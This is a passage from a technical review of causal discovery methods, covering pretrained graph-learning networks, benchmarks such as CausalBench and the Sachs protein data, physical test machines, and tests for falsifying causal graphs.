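Standardizing simulated data does not remove every trace of how the data were generated. In the chain A → B → C, the correlation is 0.83 between A and B and 0.94 between B and C. Each variable adds the same amount of noise, but variables further down the chain inherit a larger signal, so noise makes up a smaller share of their variance. Reisach and colleagues used this pattern in a rule that orients a chain in the direction in which the correlations get stronger. On simulated chains with randomly drawn weights, the rule does better than chance, even though the chain and its reversal are Markov equivalent and the data are standardized.

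The rule depends on how the weights were drawn. If the second weight were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the correlations would be 0.83 and 0.67, and the rule would reverse the chain.

In 2023, Reisach, Weichwald and others extended the idea to graphs in general under the name R²-sortability. R² is the share of a variable's variance that all the other variables together can explain. It does not depend on units, and it tends to increase along the causal order in common simulations. Sorting by R² could match or beat established algorithms on standardized data. But in the chain with weights of 1.5, the R² values are 0.69, 0.91 and 0.88, so sorting puts A first but swaps B and C. It is an open question how common it is for R² to increase along the causal order in real data, and until that is settled, a good score on standardized simulations may be partly due to this pattern.

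### Networks that learn from simulations

Researchers now also use simulations to train neural networks. They generate many data sets with known graphs and train a network to predict the graph from the data. The trained network can then predict the graph for a new data set in a single pass. CauScale (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took less than a second for 1,000 variables, while NOTEARS took about three hours.

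Peng and colleagues trained CauScale on data simulated from linear equations and small random neural networks, with Gaussian noise, and tested it on data from these and other equations. The table gives the mean average precision for graphs with 100 variables and 400 arrows. This score summarizes precision over all cutoffs for accepting an arrow, and is 100% if the model ranks every true arrow above every false one.

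| Equations in the test data | In the training data | With experiments | Observational data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Sigmoid (S-shaped) | No | 84.4% | 76.4% |
| Polynomial | No | 50.3% | 45.3% |

The 84.4% reported in the paper's abstract for unfamiliar data is the sigmoid result, the better of the two. On graphs with 1,000 variables and polynomial equations, both new, the average SHD was 3,985. The true graphs had about 2,000 arrows, so an empty graph would have scored about 2,000. The five test graphs differed widely, but every learned graph contained cycles, and removing them only reduced the average to 3,892.

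Unfamiliar noise distributions and equations reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar types of graph, which caused few problems. More data did not always help. The version trained on these equations did best with 2,000 observations, although the tests went up to 4,000. A method such as PC should keep improving as the sample grows if its assumptions hold, but a trained network has no such guarantee.

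Peng and colleagues tested the effect of hidden causes by removing the variables with the most outgoing arrows from 100-variable graphs, since these are the strongest common causes. Average precision on linear data stayed above 97% with up to eight variables hidden, but fell substantially with 64 hidden.

This test only scores arrows between the remaining variables. CauScale assumes causal sufficiency and, for each pair, chooses between no arrow and an arrow in either direction, so it cannot report a hidden cause. The result does show that CauScale seldom ranked confounded pairs above true arrows when few variables were hidden.

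Interventions in the training data may explain much of this success. With 100 variables, the training mixture contains roughly ten ordinary observations and 990 in which someone has set one variable at random. Setting X breaks its link with any hidden cause, so a confounded pair looks different from a real effect. If the hidden-variable test used the same mixture, its results are weak evidence of how well the method works on records in which nobody intervened.

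### A network that reports hidden causes

Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *FoundCause*, built a network that learns from observational data. For each pair of variables, it estimates the probability of an arrow in each direction and the probability that the pair shares a hidden cause. An arrow and a hidden cause can both have high probability for the same pair, so the model can represent a hidden cause that exaggerates a real effect, the case that FCI cannot detect.

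FoundCause has eight slots for possible hidden causes. For each slot k and variable i, it estimates the probability Sᵢₖ that the hidden cause affects the variable. The probability that i and j share at least one hidden cause is then

1 − (1 − Sᵢ₁Sⱼ₁)(1 − Sᵢ₂Sⱼ₂) … (1 − Sᵢ₈Sⱼ₈)

For example, if the first slot has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for the two variables, the second has 0.5 and 0.4, and the remaining slots have zero, the result is 1 − 0.28 × 0.80 ≈ 0.78. FoundCause then adjusts this figure using statistics of the pair, such as the correlation between the two variables.

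Blöbaum and colleagues compared it with 18 other methods on 14 data sets, eight simulated from published graphs and six measured in real systems. They standardized the data for the older methods. The table gives averages for some of the methods. GRaSP searches for an ordering of the variables that allows a graph with a good score. I calculated the last row from the numbers of arrows and variables.

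| Method | F₁ | SHD per variable |
|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.531 | 0.875 |
| GRaSP | 0.516 | 1.380 |
| FCI | 0.463 | 1.463 |
| CauScale | 0.365 | 1.191 |
| NOTEARS | 0.309 | 1.190 |
| Join all pairs with a correlation above 0.3 | 0.304 | 2.665 |
| No arrows at all | 0 | 1.35 |

NOTEARS scored hardly better on F₁ than joining every pair of variables with a noticeable correlation, which fits what Reisach and colleagues found on standardized data. CauScale did much worse than on its own simulations, although here it had no experimental data to learn from, and two of the data sets had fewer variables than any it was trained on. GRaSP and FCI scored slightly worse on SHD than an empty graph, partly because they leave some edges undirected when the data cannot determine the direction, and each undirected edge counts as one mistake even if the two variables are truly connected.

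FoundCause was best on average by both measures, but its lead in F₁ was small, and a score of 0.531 means that many arrows were missing or wrong. Modeling hidden causes did not improve the arrows. When Blöbaum and colleagues retrained the network without the component for hidden causes, F₁ rose to 0.571 and SHD per variable fell to 0.828. They trained each version only once, so chance could account for some of the difference.

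They also hid variables and checked whether the methods could find the confounded pairs. CDFM, in the last column, is another pretrained network that can mark hidden causes. The scores are F₁ for the pairs each method flagged:

| Test data | FoundCause | FCI | CDFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data from FoundCause's training simulator | 0.299 | 0.197 | 0.111 |
| Five benchmark networks, 15% of variables hidden, all with at least two effects | 0.152 | 0.202 | 0.126 |
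| The 14 data sets, a random 15% of variables hidden | 0.087 | 0.064 | 0.052 |

Even on data from its own simulator, FoundCause scored about 0.30. If precision and recall were equal, seven out of ten pairs it flagged as confounded would be false alarms, and it would miss seven out of ten confounded pairs. On the benchmark networks, FCI, which needs no training, did better. FCI cannot flag a pair if one variable also affects the other, but leaving out such pairs did not change the best method in any row.

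### What the simulators assume

*Addressing pitfalls in implicit unobserved confounding synthesis* (Sun, Markham and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the usual way of representing hidden causes in simulations. Many researchers draw correlated noise terms for the recorded variables instead of simulating the hidden ones. Not every table of covariances is mathematically possible, so they ensure a valid one by setting the variance of each noise term to 1 plus the sum of the absolute values of its covariances with the others.

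This limits how strong a widely shared hidden cause can be. Suppose one hidden cause affects 11 variables equally, so every pair of noise terms has covariance c. Each noise term then has variance 1 + 10c, and the correlation between any two is c / (1 + 10c), which stays below 0.1 however large c is. A real hidden cause could produce correlations close to 1. Such simulations therefore exclude the strong, pervasive hidden causes that DeCAMFounder depends on.

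Sun and colleagues also object that common protocols add a hidden cause shared by two variables only if neither variable affects the other. An algorithm can then do well without being tested on a hidden cause that exaggerates a real effect. Many protocols also assume that no observed variable affects the hidden causes. Sun and colleagues recommend simulating a full graph and then hiding some of its variables.

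The training data for FoundCause follow this approach. They also include more than 18 families of nonlinear equations and many kinds of noise, which should make the model less sensitive to unfamiliar data than CauScale. But they label two variables that share a hidden cause as not confounded if their correlation is below 0.1. In a case like the earlier smoking example, where the correlation was zero, FoundCause would learn to report an effect of smoking but no hidden cause.

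Some training data sets also pool several experimental conditions and label two variables as confounded if both shift between conditions and are correlated in the pooled data. It makes sense to treat the condition as an unrecorded common cause, but a user who sees a high probability of confounding can't tell whether the confounding comes from a hidden variable within one population or from mixing several populations.

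When the data cannot settle a question, a trained network's answer depends on its simulator. For example, given only two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.8, the network can at best report how often its simulator produced each possible explanation for such data. About half of the data sets that FoundCause's simulator generates specifically for two variables include a hidden variable. If Blöbaum and colleagues had chosen a different share, the model would have learned to give a different probability for the same data. They acknowledge that the training data act as a prior.

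The choice of simulator also complicates comparisons. FoundCause standardizes its input data, but one of the 45 statistics it calculates per pair still depends on the variables' units, so some information about variance can get through. Removing all 45 lowered F₁ from 0.531 to 0.169, but nobody has measured how much this one contributes. Blöbaum and colleagues excluded the benchmarks from training but designed some of the simulated data to resemble two of them, including the protein data. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compares older and pretrained methods under a common protocol, treats overlap between training and test simulators as a central difficulty in judging pretrained models. CauScale's drop in accuracy from linear to polynomial equations shows how much this overlap can affect results.

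## Learned graphs tested against real interventions

Data from a real system avoid the problem of overlap between training and test simulators, but the true graph is usually unknown. Interventions partly make up for this. If a learned graph is correct, changing A should normally change B when a path of arrows leads from A to B, and should not change B when there is no such path. Anyone who can change A can check this without knowing the rest of the graph.

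### Eleven molecules in immune cells

The best-known data of this kind come from Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005), in *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*. They measured 11 proteins and lipids that relay signals inside human T cells. They measured each cell individually, so each one supplied one row of data. The 5,400 cells came from nine experimental conditions. Two conditions only stimulated the cells in a general way, while each of the other seven used a chemical that activates or inhibits a more specific target, such as the protein Mek.

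A score-based search returned many DAGs that fit well. The researchers took 500 of them and kept the arrows that appeared in at least 85%, a threshold that *Identifying significant edges in graphical models of molecular networks* calls arbitrary. This left 17 arrows, which they compared with the biological literature:

- 15 matched well-established connections, although one of these pointed the wrong way.
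- 2 matched connections that at least one earlier study had reported.
- 3 well-established connections were missing from the graph.

*Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data* reports this as 17 true positives and no false positives, which overlooks the reversed arrow.

Sachs and colleagues also tested the graph on a new intervention. None of the nine conditions had acted directly on the protein Erk. The graph had an arrow from Erk to another protein, Akt, but no path from Erk to a third, PKA, even though Erk and PKA were correlated. Suppressing Erk should therefore change Akt but not PKA. When the researchers suppressed one form of the protein, Erk1, Akt activity fell (p = 0.00009) and PKA activity showed no clear change (p = 0.28). Suppressing the other form, Erk2, did not affect Akt. The graph has a single variable for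 Erk1 and Erk2, so it could not have predicted this difference.

An experiment like this can expose a false arrow caused by hidden confounding. If a hidden cause had been the only link between Erk and Akt, suppressing Erk1 would not have changed Akt. But the experiment tested only two of the 110 ordered pairs of molecules, and the evidence for most of the other arrows is the comparison with the literature.

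The researchers also ran the search on 1,200 cells from the conditions without specific interventions. It found only ten connections, eight of which had support in the literature, and could not determine the direction of any. They concluded that interventions are critical, especially for establishing direction. The smaller sample probably explains some of the missing connections, since accuracy also fell sharply when they kept only 420 cells from the full data.

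### Why the consensus graph is a disputed standard

Researchers now often use the literature's version of this network as the true graph when they test new algorithms, but the version varies. *Causal Learning From Predictive Modeling for Observational Data* uses 18 connections, and *Bayesian Network Structure Learning Method Based on Causal Direction Graph* uses 20. These totals seem to come from the original counts. The 15 established connections that the search found and the 3 it missed make 18, and the 2 reported ones bring the total to 20. If so, the structural Hamming distance of the 2005 graph is 6 from the 18-connection version and 4 from the 20-connection version.

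The larger version would then depend on the data, because Sachs and colleagues would have included its two extra arrows after the search found them and then looked for supporting reports. One report was on rat heart cells and the other on colon cancer cells. This is fairly weak support for an arrow in human T cells, since Hill, Nesser and colleagues (2017), in *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling*, found that causal signaling networks depend on the biological context.

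The paper with 20 connections also labels 17 of them high-confidence and three low-confidence. The original study used "high-confidence" for the 17 arrows that the search returned, so the three low-confidence connections are probably the ones the search missed, which biologists considered well established.

*Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2026) uses the 20-edge graph but lists four reasons why it is controversial: uncertainty about what each chemical acted on, possible feedback loops, unmeasured confounding, and conflicts between the graph and the data. For example, if an inhibitor of Mek also acted on Akt, an algorithm could draw a false arrow from Mek to Akt.

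A DAG has to leave out at least one arrow of every feedback loop. Sachs and colleagues think this is the most likely reason for the three missing connections. They could not follow a loop over time because measuring these molecules requires fixing the cell, which stops its reactions.

They also describe their method as relatively robust to unmeasured molecules. This is reasonable when the unmeasured molecule lies between two measured ones. For instance, the arrow from PKC to Mek probably represents an effect that passes through an unmeasured form of the protein Raf, and it correctly implies that changing PKC changes Mek. But Ghosh and colleagues found that an unmeasured common cause can produce a false arrow with a high posterior probability.

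When a new algorithm's graph differs from the consensus graph, either one may be wrong, and comparing them cannot show which. Researchers also learn little about distribution shift from this comparison. They could study it by training on eight of the nine conditions and predicting the ninth.

### Scoring a graph with held-out knockdowns

*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) scores learned arrows against interventions, so it doesn't need a true graph. Its data record gene activity in single cells after a CRISPR-based tool has reduced the activity of one chosen gene (a knockdown). One data set uses K562, a leukemia cell line, and has 622 knocked-down genes. The other uses RPE1, a retinal cell line, and has 383. Each data set contains about 163,000 cells, including about 11,000 without a knockdown. The benchmark includes only knockdowns that changed the activity of at least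 50 genes.

The researchers set aside 20% of the cells for evaluation, with the same mix of knockdowns as in the training data. They then calculate two scores:

- The mean Wasserstein distance measures how strongly the learned arrows correspond to real effects. For each arrow A → B, it compares B's activity in cells where A was knocked down with B's activity in untouched cells. If the knockdown lowers B by 0.5 in every cell, the distance is 0.5. A higher average over all arrows is better.
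- The false omission rate measures what the graph leaves out. It is the share of pairs with no path from A to B for which knocking down A nevertheless changes B, according to a test at the 5% level. Lower is better, and a graph that missed nothing would score about 5% because of chance results.

An invented example shows what these scores reward. Let the true graph be A → B → C, with B = A + noise and C = 1.5B + noise, and let each knockdown lower its gene by one unit. Ignoring chance results, the scores are:

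| Learned graph | Mean Wasserstein distance | False omissions |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C (true) | 1.25 | 0 of 3 pairs |
| A → B → C and A → C | 1.33 | 0 of 3 pairs |
| A → C and B → C | 1.50 | 1 of 4 pairs |
| A → B only | 1.00 | 2 of 5 pairs |

The second graph contains a false direct edge from A to C, yet it beats the true graph on one score and equals it on the other. This happens because knocking down A changes C, and neither score accounts for the effect passing through B. Chevalley and colleagues acknowledge this but expect direct effects to be stronger, which would be right if effects usually weakened at each step.

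The scores are better at detecting false arrows caused by hidden confounding. If two genes only share a hidden cause, knocking down one leaves the other unchanged, so an arrow between them adds nothing to the total and lowers the average. Feedback can also worsen the scores, because an acyclic graph can contain only one of the two arrows between genes that affect each other, and the missing one can count as a false omission. But a poor score is not enough to tell whether confounding, feedback or measurement noise caused it. The scores also do not test distribution shift, because the held-out cells come from the same experiments as the training cells.

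### Whether the interventions helped

In the original benchmark, methods that use interventions did no better than methods that don't, although in theory they should, because interventions narrow down the set of possible graphs. GIES, a version of the score-based method GES that can use interventions, was no better than GES itself. GRNBoost, which ranks genes by how well they predict one another, came first on K562 and second on RPE1. The variance-sorting baseline of Reisach and colleagues came third on K562 and first on RPE1. Neither uses interventions. DCDI-G, the best method that does, came second on K562 and third on RPE1.

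This comparison was somewhat unfair to the causal methods. Most of them were too slow for hundreds of genes, so the researchers divided the genes into groups, ran each method on every group separately and merged the results. A gene outside a group could then be a hidden common cause of genes inside it, which would violate causal sufficiency within that group even if the complete data satisfied it.

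Chevalley and colleagues then organized a contest to find methods that made better use of the knockdowns. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The table shows some of the K562 results, first with all the knockdowns and then with a random 25% of them. W is the mean Wasserstein distance and FOR is the false omission rate.

| Method | W, all | FOR, all | W, 25% | FOR, 25% |
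|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Difference (1,000 arrows) | 0.590 | 17.0% | 0.401 | 17.7% |
| Guanlab (1,000 arrows) | 0.495 | 17.0% | 0.354 | 17.9% |
| BetterBoost | 0.447 | 16.5% | 0.345 | 18.3% |
| SparseRC | 0.357 | 16.5% | 0.291 | 16.4% |
| DCDI-G | 0.183 | 18.2% | 0.175 | 17.7% |
| GIES | 0.155 | 18.3% | 0.153 | 17.9% |
| GRNBoost | 0.133 | 12.6% | not listed | not listed |

The first four methods are contest entries, and all found much stronger effects than the older methods did. GRNBoost still missed the fewest effects, but its arrows were the weakest on average.

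Mean Difference is also the simplest of the entries. For each knocked-down gene, it compares every other gene's average activity with the average in untouched cells and keeps the pairs with the largest differences. The Wasserstein score measures almost the same quantity on the held-out cells. The method's success therefore shows that the effects of a knockdown reappear in new cells from the same experiment, but it is little evidence about which effects are direct. The contest report similarly criticizes Mean Difference, Guanlab and BetterBoost for considering each pair of genes separately, which means many of their arrows probably represent indirect effects, and for not extrapolating well to genes that nobody knocked down.

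A causal graph should be most useful for genes with no direct comparison available. SparseRC learns a graph using the acyclicity constraint from NOTEARS, and assumes linear effects that start from a small number of active genes. With a quarter of the knockdowns, its Wasserstein score fell by 18%, compared with 32% for Mean Difference, and it had the lowest false omission rate on K562. Mean Difference still had the highest Wasserstein score.

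Another way to fill the gap would be to predict the missing knockdowns with a neural network. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes* (2026), Alwani and Wang passed the predictions of four such networks to four causal discovery algorithms. They report that the networks overestimate knockdown effects and that this makes the causal graph harder to recover.

### Learned graphs that hardly overlap

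Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, investigated why good results on simulations do not carry over to real data. On clean simulated data with ten genes, the two best methods were AVICI, a pretrained network, and DCDI. They scored 0.92 and 0.90 on a version of F₁ that gives more weight to precision, while Mean Difference scored 0.80. AVICI and DCDI became much less accurate when the researchers simulated the noise of real measurements, in which counts vary randomly and many genes wrongly appear inactive. With 40 genes and this noise, Mean Difference was the best method.

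Mean Difference also tended to score highest on real data from melanoma cells in which CRISPR had targeted 248 genes, 221 of which remained after quality control. As in CausalBench, the scores depended on which genes respond to an intervention, so they favored a method that measures this directly. In tests on random selections of 40 genes, Bicycle, which allows feedback loops, came second at predicting which genes would respond. This might be because it can represent feedback, but it also has a more suitable model of the measurement noise.

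The learned graphs had very little in common. Sprengel and Velten measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of arrows two graphs share by the number that appear in at least one. For 40 genes selected for their favorable data, the highest value was 0.28, between two versions of DCDI. For all 221 genes, the highest value was 0.048.

The low overlap between the learned graphs limits how accurate the methods can be, even though nobody knows the true graph. No two learned graphs have a Jaccard index above 0.048, so if we measure distance as one minus the Jaccard index, any two are at least 0.952 apart. By the triangle inequality, their distances to the true graph must add up to at least 0.952. At least one of the two must then be 0.476 or more from the true graph, which means a Jaccard index with it of at most 0.524. So at most one of the learned graphs can overlap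 with the true graph by more than about 52%, and there may well be none that does.

### Machines with a known causal structure

In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two physical systems that are simple enough to understand. One is a light tunnel with a colored lamp, two rotating polarizing filters, and light sensors before, between and after the filters. The other is a wind tunnel with two fans, an adjustable hatch and several barometers. A computer controls both machines and can collect millions of observations a day.

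In their graphs, an arrow from X to Y means that changing X changes later measurements of Y. They drew the arrows from physics and from how the machines work, then checked them with randomized experiments. They warn that a missing arrow does not prove there is no effect, since the effect could be too weak to detect. The wind tunnel also has some hidden confounding, because the air pressure outside it affects all the barometers.

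They gave three discovery algorithms data of the kind each was designed for:

- GES received 10,000 observations from the light tunnel without interventions. It found the strong linear effects of the lamp on the sensors and on the electric current, but had trouble with the filters and with some small lights next to the sensors.
- UT-IGSP also received 1,000 observations from each of several interventions, without being told what had changed. It had the same strengths and weaknesses.
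- PCMCI+ received 10,000 observations over time from the wind tunnel. It found few of the true arrows and did about as well as random guessing.

The UT-IGSP result is probably optimistic because Gamella and colleagues report the settings that gave the best precision and recall, which a user could not identify without knowing the true graph.

The filters would be difficult even if their effects were strong. The share of light that gets through the second filter is cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the two filters. If both angles vary independently and evenly over the full circle, their difference is spread evenly whatever the value of θ₁, so the light reading is independent of θ₁. By the same reasoning, it is independent of θ₂, although the two angles together determine how much light gets through. This violates faithfulness without any finely tuned coefficients. The PC algorithm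 would remove the line between each angle and the sensor in its first round of tests, even with a perfect test and unlimited data.

In a separate task, a program had to find the formula for the filters from data. It succeeded every time on simulated data with Gaussian noise, but on real measurements from the tunnel, its answer depended on its random starting point.

The chambers can also produce data with feedback. In one configuration of the wind tunnel, the computer adjusts the fans to keep the pressure constant. If someone opens the hatch, the fans compensate, so the hatch may seem to have no effect on the pressure. Gamella and colleagues provide data from this configuration, but their own wind-tunnel discovery task used data in which the fans and other controls varied at random. Researchers can also create hidden confounding by deleting the lamp settings from the data, which leaves the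 light readings with an unrecorded common cause.

A method that fails in the chambers is unlikely to be reliable in a cell, but success is much weaker evidence that it will be reliable there, because the chambers have to stay small and simple for their graphs to be trustworthy.

### Prediction after a change

Gamella and colleagues also used the chambers to test predictions under distribution shift. In the first task, they trained linear regressions on 100 observations to predict the infrared reading of the first light sensor. They then tested the regressions on new data collected after they changed the lamp, a filter or the exposure time of other readings.

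The regression that used only the lamp's three color settings, which are causes of the infrared reading, was the most stable. Adding readings that are not causes made predictions more accurate on data like the training data, but less accurate when an intervention affected those readings. For example, the same sensor's visible-light reading has its own exposure time. Changing that exposure time alters the visible-light reading but not the infrared one, so the relationship the regression learned between them no longer holds.

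This agrees with the argument from the factorization, but the choice of interventions helped the regression on the lamp settings succeed. The infrared reading also has an exposure time setting, which the researchers did not change. Changing it would have altered how the reading responds to the lamp, and this regression would probably have failed too. The task therefore does not test what happens when the outcome's own mechanism changes.

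In the other two tasks, neural networks predicted the lamp's color from photographs and the position of the hatch from a pressure curve. Both became less accurate under distribution shift. For the hatch, changing how many readings the barometer combined into one measurement was enough to reduce accuracy. The experimenters set the color and the hatch position themselves, so neither had any causes in the data, and the networks could learn only from effects. A predictor restricted to causes would have had no features and could only have predicted the average.

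## Testing a graph when the true graph is unknown

Most researchers with a causal graph cannot run experiments to test it, but they can check whether their data show the conditional independences that the graph implies. Nearly every graph fails some of these checks, including graphs that experts consider correct, so researchers must decide how many failures are too many. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing the graph with copies of it in which the variable names are shuffled.

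### Counting failed independences

Given its direct causes, each variable should be independent of every other variable that it does not affect. The chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄ → X₅ therefore implies six independences that we can test:

- X₃ and X₁ given X₂
- X₄ and each of X₁ and X₂ given X₃
- X₅ and each of X₁, X₂ and X₃ given X₄

If every test used a 5% significance level and worked as intended, a correct graph would fail about 5% of its tests. Eulig and colleagues counted the failures of three graphs that are widely accepted or at least plausible:

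| Data | Variables | Arrows | Observations | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein signaling in T cells | 11 | 19 | 853 | 8% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 9 | 398 | 50% |
| Delays in a cloud application | 39 | 40 | 432 | 22% |

The first row uses the data of Sachs and colleagues with another version of the consensus graph. The cloud application consists of small services that call one another. If service A calls service B, a delay in B also delays A, so the assumed causal graph reverses the direction of the calls.

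All three graphs failed more than 5% of their tests. The graphs could be missing arrows or hidden common causes, or the tests could be rejecting true independences too often.

### Why the tests cannot be trusted to be right 95% of the time

Ideally, a test of whether X and Y are independent given Z would wrongly reject independence at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that if Z is continuous, any such test detects a real dependence at most 5% of the time, however strong the dependence and however large the sample. This is no better than rejecting independence at random 5% of the time.

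No two observations have exactly the same value of Z, so we cannot hold Z fixed and have to assume that observations with similar values are comparable. But suppose the digits of Z from the 20th decimal place onwards encode the value of X. The exact value of Z then determines X, so X and Y are independent given Z, even if they are strongly related. In practice, data from this distribution look the same as data in which X and Y really do depend on each other given Z. A test that keeps false positives rare in the first case will therefore also rarely detect the dependence in the second.

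The problem disappears if Z has only two values, because we can test for an association between X and Y within each group. It also doesn't occur when there is no Z, because shuffling the values of X shows how strong an association would arise by chance.

Every useful test therefore has to rule out some distributions by assumption. Shah and Peters propose one whose assumptions are easy to judge. It uses regression to predict X from Z and Y from Z, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid only if the regressions estimate the true averages of X and Y given Z closely enough. Roughly, the product of the mean squared errors of these two estimates must be much smaller than 1/n, so with 10,000 observations, mean squared errors well below 0.01 each would be enough. The test misses dependences that leave the prediction errors uncorrelated, such as when X affects only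 the spread of Y.

In simulations by Eulig and colleagues with 400 observations, the false alarm rate of a common kernel-based test rose with the size of the graph. In some settings, the true graph failed up to 20% of its tests even after standard corrections for multiple testing. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Don't Test What You Can Deduce*, point out that tests also lose power as the number of variables in Z grows, so they often miss real dependences. A correct graph could therefore fail more of its tests than a wrong one, for example 22% compared with 5%.

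### Shuffling the names

The permutation test uses wrong graphs as a baseline:

1. List the independences that the graph implies, test each one on the data and count the failures.
2. Keep the arrows where they are, but shuffle the variable names among the points. Count the failures of the relabeled graph in the same way, and repeat this many times, e.g. 1,000.
3. Calculate the share of relabeled graphs that have no more failures than the original. This is the first p-value.
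4. Calculate the share of relabeled graphs that are Markov equivalent to the original. This is the second p-value, which requires no data.

A relabeled graph implies as many independences as the original, with conditioning sets of the same sizes, so a test that produces too many false alarms should affect both graphs to a similar extent.

The null hypothesis is that the graph is no better than one with randomly placed names, so a low first p-value is good news for the graph. With a threshold of 5%, the decision rule is:

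- If the second p-value is above 5%, the test cannot falsify the graph, because too many relabeled graphs imply the same independences.
- If the second is at most 5% and the first is above 5%, the test falsifies the graph.
- If both are at most 5%, the graph survives.

Take the chain X → Y → Z, which implies only that X and Z are independent given Y. There are six ways to place the names:

| Variable in the middle | Graphs | Implied independence |
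|---|---|---|
| Y | X → Y → Z and Z → Y → X | X and Z given Y |
| X | Y → X → Z and Z → X → Y | Y and Z given X |
| Z | X → Z → Y and Y → Z → X | X and Y given Z |

Only the two graphs in the first row are Markov equivalent to the original, so the second p-value is 2/6 = 1/3, and the test cannot falsify the chain. This is true even if the data fit the chain perfectly, because the reversed chain would fit equally well and the first p-value would also be 1/3.

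Longer chains have many more relabelings, but still only the original and its reversal are equivalent. The second p-value is therefore 2/24 = 8.3% for four variables and 2/120 = 1.7% for five, so the test can falsify a chain at the 5% level only if the chain has at least five variables. A graph that joins every pair of variables implies no independences, so its second p-value is 1.

### How graphs from experts and algorithms fared

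Eulig and colleagues first tried the test on simulated graphs with 10 to 30 variables, using 1,000 observations. The true graphs had average p-values below 0.5%, so the test did not falsify them. To imitate an expert with partial knowledge, the researchers kept the true arrows among some of the variables and placed the other arrows at random. Judging by average p-values, the test falsified these graphs at the 1% level when the expert knew 60% of the variables or fewer.

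They also simulated experts who add, remove and reverse individual arrows. On the simulated data, the test falsified these graphs once the structural Hamming distance (the number of wrong arrows) was at least 1.5 times the number of true arrows. The test is not very demanding, since an empty graph has a distance of only 1 per true arrow.

At the 5% level, the test did not falsify the accepted graph for any of the three real data sets, even though some of the independences these graphs imply failed in the data. It did falsify the imitated experts' graphs for the same data if the experts knew 80% of the variables or fewer, or if they made at least one mistake for every two true arrows. But the accepted protein graph had a p-value of 3.1%, so the 1% threshold used in the simulations would have falsified it.

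When a graph came from an algorithm, the researchers learned it from half of the data and tested it on the other half. On the protein data, the graphs from NOTEARS and from CAM, which assumes that the effects of different causes add up, were not significantly better than random. The graphs from LiNGAM, which assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise, passed the test and were also the closest to the consensus graph.

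On simulated data with nonlinear effects, the average results were:

| Algorithm | First p-value | Wrong arrows per true arrow |
|---|---|---|
| LiNGAM | 0.5% | 1.5 |
| NOTEARS | 1.4% | 1.7 |
| CAM | 3.1% | 3.8 |

All three average p-values are below 5%, but by this count an empty graph would have been closer to the true graph than the average graph from any of these algorithms. CAM was the only algorithm whose graphs tended to have fewer mistakes when their p-values were lower.

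The test is even less informative for a graph built by an algorithm such as PC, which removes lines when it finds independences, because the graph will pass the tests that produced it. Eulig and colleagues note that evidence for the graph can come only from independences that the algorithm neither used nor could have deduced from those it used.

### The hidden cause that survives

The test only checks pairs of variables without an arrow between them, so it can miss a hidden common cause of two variables that are already connected by one. Suppose the arrows in the chain of five variables are all correct, but a hidden cause also affects X₁ and X₂. All six independences still hold, because X₁ is associated with the later variables only through X₂. Both p-values are 1.7%, so the test doesn't reject the graph, even though the correlation between X₁ and X₂ may greatly overstate the effect of X₁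 on X₂.

If the hidden cause affects X₂ and X₃ instead, one independence fails. X₁ and X₃ are now dependent given X₂, because X₂ is a collider between X₁ and the hidden cause. The graph still passes. Even with perfect independence tests, only one of the other 119 relabelings (the one that swaps X₁ and X₂) has as few failures, so the first p-value is again 2/120. The researcher would learn more from which independence failed than from the p-value.

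"Better than random" is therefore a much weaker claim than "correct". Eulig and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem a low standard, but reply that many simulated experts and algorithms failed to meet it.

### Tests that use other evidence

Three related tests do not rely on counting failed independences:

| Test | What it judges | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | A graph | Independences in the data and those the graph implies |
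| Self-compatibility | An algorithm | Graphs learned from different subsets of the variables |
| Leave-one-variable-out | An algorithm | The predicted and actual relation between two variables it never saw together |
| Outlier test | A graph | How an unusual event spread and how it should have spread |

**Self-compatibility.** Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Compatibility*, run an algorithm on several subsets of the variables and check whether the resulting graphs could all be parts of one larger graph. In the earlier example Z₁ → X ↔ Y ← Z₂, X and Y share a hidden cause, but neither causes the other. Given only Z₁, X and Y, PC finds that Z₁ and Y are independent and returns Z₁ → X ← Y, which implies that setting X does not change Y. Given only X, Y and Z₂, it returns X → Y ← Z₂, which implies that raising X by one unit raises Y by 0.49, so the two graphs cannot both be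 right.

The paper's example has the same contradiction, but it comes from an exact cancellation rather than a hidden cause. Splitting the observations into random halves would not have helped in either example, because PC would make the same mistakes in each half. FCI, which allows for hidden causes, would not produce a contradiction in our example.

A contradiction shows that one of the algorithm's assumptions is false or that the sample is too small, but it does not show which. It is also evidence against the algorithm rather than a particular graph, since the graph learned from all the variables may still be correct.

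Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. Faller and colleagues describe an algorithm that sorts the variables by an arbitrary rule and joins every pair with both an arrow and a hidden cause. Its graphs never contradict each other, because none of them determines the effect of an intervention. PC would also be consistent on the chain in which X₁ and X₂ share a hidden cause, since the independences are those of an ordinary chain. Faller and colleagues found that more disagreement was associated with more wrong arrows, but they do not specify how much disagreement is enough to reject a result, as a later paper points out.

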